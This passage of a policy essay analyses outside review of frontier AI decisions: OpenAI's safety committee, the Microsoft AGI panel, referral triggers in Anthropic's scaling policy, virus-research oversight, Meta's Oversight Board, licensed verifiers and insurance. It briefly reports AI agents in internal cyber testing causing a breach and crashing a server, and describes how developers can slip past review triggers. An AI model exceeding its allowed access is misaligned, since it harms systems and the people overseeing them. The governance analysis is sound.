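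Other terms protect the committee from commercial pressure. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Delaware also obtained advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

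The committee still had these powers in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's compliance. The coalition quotes Kolter's testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, though it comes from the committee's own chair, and OpenAI has not given details of the delays.

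Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. A year later the coalition had doubts about how the terms worked in practice. OpenAI had not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders could not tell what the committee had to approve. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that they had staff. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to give the nonprofit a second director who was not on that board, and by September it had not done so.

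The Hugging Face breach exposed a different limit, which is that reviewers can't veto a decision they never hear about. The models were in internal testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. The committee's approval right may cover decisions like these, because its remit includes developing models as well as releasing them. However, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

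Even if this veto works perfectly, OpenAI's own directors hold it. The attorneys general can go to court over a breach of the terms, but they do not review the releases.

### A panel to verify artificial general intelligence

OpenAI also agreed to let outside experts decide whether it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The decision has large commercial consequences because some of Microsoft's rights as OpenAI's investor and partner depended on it. OpenAI could originally declare AGI on its own, as TechRadar explains. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

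Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Microsoft (2025), verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would end after 2030 in any case. The agreement was commercial and gave the panel no power over releases, but it shows how experts can make a binding finding on one question while the parties remain responsible for everything else.

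That question may have been more financial than scientific. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts reports that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Verifying that would require accountants more than computer scientists. Reviewers asked under a referral procedure whether a model is "safe" could face the same problem, since the answer depends on how much risk someone has decided to accept.

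The panel appears to have lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the process for determining AGI was unchanged. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and he is surely right about the payments and the exclusivity. The companies did not say what happened to the research rights, so the panel could still formally have a minor role. OpenAI and Microsoft can drop the panel whenever they both want to, but OpenAI can't end its memorandum with California without the attorney general's consent.

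### Silence, ties, deadlines and emergencies

A referral procedure also needs rules for when reviewers don't answer, can't agree or have no time. The published terms of these arrangements leave many of those cases open.

| | British nuclear safety committees | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Microsoft–OpenAI panel, October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | No default in Condition 13 | Unclear | Revenue share continues; research rights end after 2030 |
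| Split opinion | Minutes record the disagreement | No published rule | No published rule |
| Missed deadline | No deadline for advice | No published deadline | Same as no answer |
| Emergency | Faster route, approved in advance | No published rule | No published rule |

When reviewers have a veto, somebody has to decide whether their silence allows a release or blocks it. Their silence matters little when they only advise. OpenAI's memorandum supports either reading, because an approval right suggests that a release waits until the committee agrees, while a power to halt suggests that it goes ahead unless the committee acts. Kolter's reference to a "final review" suggests that releases wait in practice.

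If reviewers' silence counts as approval, a developer can submit thousands of pages just before the deadline and let time run out. If it counts as refusal, reviewers can block a release without giving a reason, and a shortage of staff could hold up the whole industry. It would make sense for the default to depend on whether the developer can reverse the decision. Silence could count as refusal for publishing a model's weights, but as approval for a release on the developer's own servers, which it can withdraw. The review period should also start only when the file is complete. California already does this for certain changes to OpenAI's structure, such as a change of control. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice, and the state's Attorney General treats a notice with missing information as not yet filed.

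A deadline for the final decision can also limit the review. The NRC said that narrowing the reactor committee's work would help the agency meet the executive order's licensing deadlines, according to Newsroom America.

The rule for ties can greatly affect how many unsafe releases a committee lets through. A committee of four, like OpenAI's in 2025, can split two against two. Suppose each member misses 20% of unsafe releases and objects to 10% of safe ones, as the outside reviewers did in the earlier worked example, and that their errors are independent. The committee would tie on about 15% of unsafe releases. If a tie lets the release go ahead, about 18% of unsafe releases pass. If a tie stops it, fewer than 3% pass, but the share of safe releases stopped rises from 0.4% to about 5%. Members who make the same mistakes would tie less often, so the rule would matter less. A committee that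 only advises doesn't need to break ties.

Stopping a runaway agent needs no review, but some emergency steps reduce one risk and increase another. For example, a developer might want to switch off a monitoring system because attackers are using it to get into the network. The British procedure suits this case well. The developer would consult the members who can be reached, act, inform the regulator, and hold a full review soon afterwards.

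### Whether reviewers should have a veto

A veto helps most when the developer understands the risk and accepts it anyway, because others would bear most of the loss. The developer could explain such a decision honestly and in detail, and it would still be bad for everyone else.

A duty to explain is also weak when nobody can undo the decision. A British operator that rejects advice gives its reasons to a regulator that can shut down the plant. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall all the copies, so an explanation given at release is nearly useless as a safeguard.

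Reviewers with a veto may rarely need to use it. A committee that could have halted OpenAI's model releases delayed them just by requesting data. OpenAI would have had less reason to wait for an adviser it could overrule.

The main argument against a veto is the British one about responsibility. A developer that regards the reviewers' approval as permission may check its own work less carefully. In the earlier example with shared errors, a fairly small loss of care cancelled the benefit of the review, and a company could become that much less careful without noticing.

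A veto can also make reviewers too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but few people will notice a useful release they delayed for no good reason. Reviewers with a veto may also receive worse information, since a company that needs their approval has a strong incentive to present its best case, while a company seeking advice can admit its doubts more freely. It is uncertain how strong this effect would be at AI developers, because those that dislike their advisers may be secretive with them too.

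Reviewers may also face political hostility even when they can't block a product. The reactor committee had no veto, and the government reduced its role anyway.

A reviewer's opinion can be binding on some decisions and advisory on others. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts but only recommends changes to policy. For AI developers, it would be reasonable to reserve the veto for the few decisions that nobody can reverse, chiefly publishing the weights of dangerous models, and to use a duty to explain for the rest.

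The duty to explain would be stronger with a standstill, which Condition 13 lacks. A developer that rejected the reviewers' advice would send its reasons to a regulator and then wait, say, 14 days before acting. The developer would still make the decision and remain responsible for it, but the regulator would have time to intervene. This works only if the regulator has the power to stop the decision and enough expertise to know when it should. Only decisions the reviewers objected to would be delayed. At the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, about one safe release in ten would wait two weeks unnecessarily.

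## Which decisions must be referred, and who decides that they qualify

A veto or a standstill has no effect on a decision that never reaches the reviewers. A referral procedure therefore needs a trigger (a condition that makes referral compulsory) and someone to judge whether a given decision meets it. Rule-makers can tie the trigger to a measured capability of the model, a type of decision, a calendar date, or a demand by the reviewers or a regulator. Who applies the trigger can matter more than its wording. An American scheme for reviewing dangerous virus research had a panel of experts and a definition that seemed sensible, but the panel saw only three projects in five years.

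### A measured capability

A capability trigger refers the models most likely to do serious harm to reviewers, whatever the developer calls them. But it misses any danger that nobody measures, and weak testing can leave a dangerous model below the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The version history of its policy still lists this lapse (Anthropic, 2026).

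Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires it to send the report to at least one outside reviewer if two conditions hold. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Second, the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that elects some of the directors) can each decide alone that the second condition holds. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not meet the first condition unless it also crossed the research threshold.

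Even when both conditions hold, the review doesn't have to come before the decision. The chief executive and the policy officer approve the report and any plans that depend on it. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later. For now, it requires that the report be reviewed, which is weaker than requiring that decisions be referred to the reviewers.

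The research threshold is also hard to measure. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. To illustrate a doubling, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, a gain of about 81-fold.

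In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate for October was about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3. In the same illustration,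 that range corresponds to gains from 17-fold to 729-fold.

People with the same evidence can therefore reach different answers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have trouble settling the matter.

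On 10 November Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met it. Both statements can be true, as Zinner notes, but together they leave it unclear whether outside review is required, because the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold and Anthropic's determination was about the company's overall progress. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists outside review among the steps it plans once it reaches the threshold, so the better reading is that its next risk report needs one. Anthropic may not care about the distinction, since it invited METR in when no rule clearly required it to. But a company that wanted to avoid review could reasonably argue that none was required until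 a particular model crossed the threshold.

### A type of decision

A trigger can instead be a type of decision, such as publishing a model's weights or switching off a safeguard. The developer then knows in advance whether it needs a review, and the reviewers may find dangers that no test was designed to measure. But a list of decision types omits some dangerous decisions and includes many harmless ones.

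The US government uses both the type of decision and a capability test to define what qualifies for early access. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that is dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would fall outside the definition. The order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that an earlier version would have asked for up to 90 days of access.

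Officials finalised the detailed framework by early August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted Astra and called the process productive. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four agencies for the unclassified details.

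The one advantage of secrecy is that a developer can't tune a model to score just under a threshold it can't see. But developers can ask the government whether a particular model qualifies, and after a few answers they will know roughly where the threshold is, while the public still won't. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public trigger with classified tests behind it. Export controls have long worked this way. Officials published the encryption strengths and processor speeds that brought a product under the rules, but kept their methods of assessment secret. De Mooy also points out that outsiders don't know what starts the 30-day period, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends.

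### A date in the calendar, or a demand

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The schedule is fixed, so nobody has to judge whether a decision qualifies, and a developer can't avoid review by arguing that one doesn't. Yearly audits are a good way to catch gradual changes, such as staff weakening a safeguard in a dozen small steps, none of which looked worth referring. But they are too infrequent to catch urgent problems, since a release in February might not be reviewed until the following January.

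An audit can also be narrow in scope. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers assess only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

A demand trigger lets reviewers or a regulator pick out a case that no rule foresaw. Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel must give its reasons for suspecting either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either, and the alert does not suspend the model's use.

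The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it has to know roughly what to ask for, and the early warnings of the Hugging Face breach were inside OpenAI. Anthropic's Trust is better placed to know what to ask for. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to require an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and the company has to brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards. But the Trust can require a review only of the report, and it relies on the company's briefings to know when to do so.

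### The warning from virus research

The clearest example of a trigger that failed comes from American biology. In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight", known as P3CO. It required a multidisciplinary departmental panel to weigh the risks and benefits of certain experiments before one of the department's agencies funded them. The framework applied to work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, meaning one that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. The department exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

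The funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), decided whether a proposal fitted this description. By then, the NIH's scientific reviewers had already judged the proposal worth funding. By the start of 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects.

Three could be the right number if dangerous proposals are rare, but nobody could tell whether it was. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the department had never given agencies a standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. Staff could interpret the phrase in different ways, so the department had no assurance that it was seeing all the research it should. The office recommended that the department write a standard.

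One grant shows how much depended on that phrase. NIH decided that work by EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, on bat coronaviruses did not need the panel's review, because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people. As a precaution, it required the charity to report at once if a modified virus grew ten times as well as the original, so that NIH could review the work again. In one experiment, mice infected with a modified virus became sicker than those infected with the original. NIH later said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. (NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.) The precaution suggests that NIH's staff saw some risk and chose to manage it themselves instead of referring the work to the panel, though the panel might have made the same choice.

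In May 2024 the White House science office published a broader policy to replace the framework. It covered research funded by any federal agency. The scientists who wanted to do the work would assess it first, and their institution would check it before the funding agency became involved. More people would look at each proposal, but the scientists and their institution would benefit from the grant. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this type in the meantime.

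NIH stood to earn nothing from the experiments it funded, and it still referred very few of them. A frontier AI developer that applies its own trigger has revenue and a competitive position at stake. P3CO's trigger also depended on a forecast of what an experiment would produce, and Anthropic now applies its research threshold partly by forecast. Developers can still take part in the decision, since they know about a new model months before anyone else does, but reviewers need a way to find out what they were not sent. British nuclear operators give their safety committees a schedule of future referrals for this purpose. An AI developer could also give its reviewers a short list of the decisions it chose not to refer, with a reason for each, and let them review any they doubted.

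### Ways round a trigger

The easiest way to avoid a referral is to call a release a minor update. Anthropic's policy requires a separate risk analysis when the company releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A developer under time pressure could judge each new version to be only slightly better than the last. Measuring change from the last version that outsiders reviewed would address this. Anthropic used to have a similar rule for its own testing, which called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Under that rule, four updates of 1.5 times each would have required an assessment, because together they amount to about a fivefold increase.

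A developer can also avoid referral by splitting one large step into several that each fall below the referral threshold. De Mooy warns that developers can structure training to stay under a compute threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, or add dangerous abilities afterwards through fine-tuning that uses little compute. A developer could also release a model one month and the tools that make it dangerous the next. Merger law has dealt with this problem for decades. The EU's merger regulation treats two or more transactions between the same parties within two years as a single deal, dated to the last of them. A rule for AI could add up training, tools and access over a fixed period, and require a referral when the total crosses the threshold.

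Redefining the threshold is harder to police, because there are often good reasons to do it. In February 2026 Anthropic described its research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but in April the company clarified that it meant doubling the pace of overall progress. On Cotra's rough model, AI would have to speed up researchers' work four to nine times, rather than two, to double overall progress, and perhaps ten times to keep it at that pace. In July Anthropic revised the definition again, so that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

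Anthropic's reason for the July change is sensible. It wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. Still, both revisions rejected an interpretation under which the company would have reached the threshold sooner, and the second took effect a week before the date that the August risk report covered. The board approves such changes after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic needn't publish them before the day they take effect. A stricter rule would require any change to a trigger to be referred. It would also keep the old definition in force for models already in training, and require the developer to report for about a year whether each model would have met the old definition as well as the new one.

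The fourth way decisions can escape referral is for rule-makers to leave out internal deployment. The American order's timetable counts back from a release to trusted partners, so a company could use a model for its own research for months without triggering it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could argue that much internal use is research. Anthropic's policy covers some internal models, including any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and by then the model may have been in use for weeks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports an objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions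 on internal deployment.

To close this gap, a rule could require a referral before a model first leaves the team testing it. OpenAI already holds an internal review at about that point, so the moment is not hard to identify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an earlier check. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before they begin training it or deploy it internally, and regulators to be able to block either step.

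### The cost of referring too much

Requiring developers to refer everything, to prevent these evasions, could overwhelm the reviewers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes 200 changes a year that could conceivably matter, that four of them are dangerous, and that one team of reviewers needs two weeks to examine a change properly. The team can review 26 changes a year. If it had to review all 200 in that time, it would have little more than a working day for each, and would probably approve most of them based on the developer's summary. If it took two weeks over each, one year's referrals would take more than seven years to review.

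Now suppose the developer refers only ten changes, including two of the dangerous ones. The team has time to review 16 more. If it picks them at random from the other 190, it has about a 16% chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous changes the developer held back. Random checks are therefore a poor way to catch rare dangers, though they may deter a developer that faces a heavy penalty for hiding one. The team would do better with a one-page notice of each unreferred change, which would let it choose the suspicious ones.

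Requiring too many referrals also changes how developers behave. If every update requires a 30-day review, a company that now ships improvements monthly may bundle them into two large releases a year, and reviewers will find it harder to tell which part of a large release is dangerous. A company may delay a security patch because it technically alters a safeguard, so the rule should let developers tighten safeguards first and notify the reviewers afterwards. If a capability test can trigger a long review, developers have a reason to run fewer tests, so the rule should set minimum testing requirements and treat a missing result as a reason to refer.

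## Who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewers

A developer that must refer a decision for review may still be able to choose the reviewer. The reviewer's independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them, who can remove them, and what other business they have with the developer.

A company that appoints its own reviewers can pick people who already agree with it, and then it never has to pressure them. The timing of payment matters as much as the amount. A reviewer whose contract comes up for renewal every year has a strong reason to please whoever renews it, while one paid a fixed fee in advance has little reason to please anyone. A company can also remove reviewers without dismissing them, by letting their terms expire or inviting somebody else next time. Reviewers may have other ties to the company, such as consulting work, shares or the hope of a job. Enron, the energy company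 that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position could lose the income from other services as well as the audit fee if it reports honestly.

A reviewer can fail one test and still be useful if something else compensates. For example, British nuclear operators appoint their own safety committees, but the regulator can object to any member. Governments have interests too, so the tests also apply to the reviewers they appoint.

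### Boards that companies create

Meta's Oversight Board is the largest experiment of this kind. Its 20 members review whether Meta's decisions to leave up or take down posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads follow the company's own rules and international human rights law. Meta announced the Board in 2018, while facing criticism for leaking users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica and for its part in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

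The Board does fairly well on the four tests. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other founding members, but the Board now finds its own candidates. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't take the money back, but the trust will eventually run down, and only Meta refills it. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case.

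Only the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but the company must also respond to the Board's policy recommendations. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) count more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and report that Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, the count is the Board's own, and it gives trivial and important recommendations equal weight.

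In 2023 the Board used both powers in one case. It ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. In *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino recalls that members waited anxiously after the removal order, because Hun Sen could have banned Facebook from the country. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

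Even so, Yoshino thinks the recommendations have achieved more than the binding decisions. Many of the cases that reach the Board involve plain mistakes that Meta would have corrected if anyone there had looked properly. A recommendation can deal with the cause of the mistake, such as poor training of moderators. Meta also began labelling manipulated media after the Board pointed out that it wasn't doing so. But the company can bypass the Board on policy. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and three months later the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

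Critics often say that such a board protects the company from regulation by making it look accountable. Yoshino has seen no evidence of this and points out that the EU passed its Digital Services Act anyway. A more practical problem is that no other platform joined. Rivals saw the Board as controlled by Meta, and they could read its published opinions for free. People at other platforms told Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, that their companies' reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino now thinks several companies should have funded the Board from the start, and expects that AI companies won't create anything similar until they have a crisis of their own.

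For AI companies, Yoshino and Lemos propose bodies with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. These are good protections on pay and removal. The bodies would publish reasoned decisions, some binding and some advisory, and the company would have to answer both in public. Meta's compliance with its Oversight Board is weaker evidence than it looks that AI developers would comply with such bodies. Taking down a post usually costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a new model could cost a developer tens of millions of dollars, so the developer would have much more reason to resist. The Oversight Board also picks a small number of cases to review after the event, and its members need to understand speech and human rights law. Reviewers of a model release would need to understand the model and review it before launch.

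Axon's board had much less protection. The company, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. At first it followed the board's advice, agreeing in 2019 not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the company asked about a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted against it by eight to four. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for use in schools, even though board members had asked it to hold back. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

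These members' only power was to resign, and it worked because it embarrassed Axon. But they could use it only once, and afterwards the people who had objected were gone. Axon then set up a new advisory council.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than either board, because directors it elected now make up a majority of the company's board. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In appointments and financial ties, the Trust is about as independent as a body created by a company can be.

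Removal is harder to judge because Anthropic has not published the Trust's governing agreement. Yoshino and Lemos object to this secrecy, to the trustees' one-year terms, and to shareholders' poorly understood powers to override the Trust. The short terms may matter less than Yoshino and Lemos suggest, because if trustees elect trustees, a dissenter depends on colleagues rather than the company for another term. A year is still a short time to learn the job. The override is more serious, since Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders who don't know how large that majority must be, or who could assemble it, can't tell how secure the trustees are.

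Legal protection can also fail under pressure. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, as they were entitled to do. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal lost their seats. Klonick cites this episode as a reason to doubt that the Trust would be any stronger.

### Private verifiers with a state licence

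Another approach is to use a reviewer that the company does not design. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body with a state licence to check a developer's safety practices. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, to each retain an IVO.

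The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including risk from internal deployment. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it was responding to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the response was adequate.

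The design is weak on the first two tests because the developer chooses a licensed IVO and pays it. The Department could remove the IVO by revoking its licence, for example if the IVO lost its independence from the industry. But the developer could also replace it by hiring another, and the bill's section on verification doesn't restrict this or require the developer to explain it.

The bill sets stricter rules on financial ties for auditors than for IVOs, although the auditors' job is less important. It requires a separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework, and it forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other. It also forbids pay that depends on the audit's result. For IVOs, it leaves such rules to the Department. Yet IVOs have far more room for leniency, because the bill calls a risk acceptable when a model's expected benefits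 outweigh it, and two honest people could weigh the risks and benefits very differently.

Congress hasn't passed the bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That may not hurt its chances much, because Democrats won both chambers in November and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

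Connecticut law already provides for a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). A company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but not complete protection.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the IVO model has the same flaw as credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the securities they issued, so strict agencies lost business to lenient ones. The pressure on an IVO would be even stronger because only a handful of developers are large enough to need one, and losing a single client might cost it a fifth of its income.

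Supporters reply that the licence corrects the incentive. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, welcomes the government's power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work proves unsound in practice. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the flexibility of licensing experts instead of writing technical standards into law. The bill also gives an IVO a reason to point out problems. If a model it has verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, the IVO loses its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

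The threat of closure is real but could take years to have an effect. A lenient IVO might collect fees for years before a model failed badly enough to expose it, and the Department might hesitate to close an IVO if nobody else could take over its clients. Weil adds that a government with enough expertise to judge the IVOs could judge the developers itself, which would remove much of the reason for having IVOs.

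The last point is overstated, because checking a sample of someone's work takes far fewer people than doing all of it. The bill lets the Department order a fresh assessment at any time to test an earlier finding, and if it repeated one assessment in ten, it would need about a tenth of the IVOs' staff. It would be simpler for the Department to assign an IVO to each developer and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry. Developers would still bear the cost but could no longer shop around for an IVO. However, IVOs would then have to please the Department and would have less reason to compete by improving their methods.

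### What happened when Boeing checked Boeing

American aviation shows how delegated checking can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the work for it. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected, paid and managed its own, within a unit that the FAA supervised.

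The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020, a House committee investigating the crashes reported that Boeing had known since 2012 about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived possible undue pressure.

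These employees failed all four tests, since their employer chose them, paid them, could end their careers and had an aircraft to sell. An IVO's staff would be better placed because they would work for a separate organisation. The IVO would also have to certify that its reports omitted nothing material, which directly addresses the silence at Boeing. But the regulator, like the FAA, would still depend on others to tell it what they had found. Congress kept the delegation system after the crashes. In December 2020 it required the FAA to approve each new representative individually and prohibited companies from interfering with them, but it did not change who pays them.

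### Insurers in place of verifiers

To prevent lenient reviews, Weil would have the state require each large developer to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, set a premium and insist on safeguards. The insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk.

The developer would still choose and pay its checker, so the arrangement fails the first two tests as clearly as an IVO does. Weil argues that this matters less when leniency is expensive. The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electricity because they had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people at risk if it is unsafe. With AI, many of the potential victims are neither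 customers nor users.

An insurance policy could also work rather like a referral procedure. Weil suggests that the insurer would have to reassess the developer whenever it did a new frontier training run, published a model's weights or found an unexpected new capability. The state would mostly have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which it already knows how to do.

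The weakness is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion available for claims. If a $2 billion cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $20 million. The insurer would bear all of it, so it has good reason to estimate that risk carefully. If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $1 billion, but the insurer's share is only $5 million because it would go bankrupt after paying out its $5 billion. An insurer that ignored the catastrophe would set its premium only $5 million too low.

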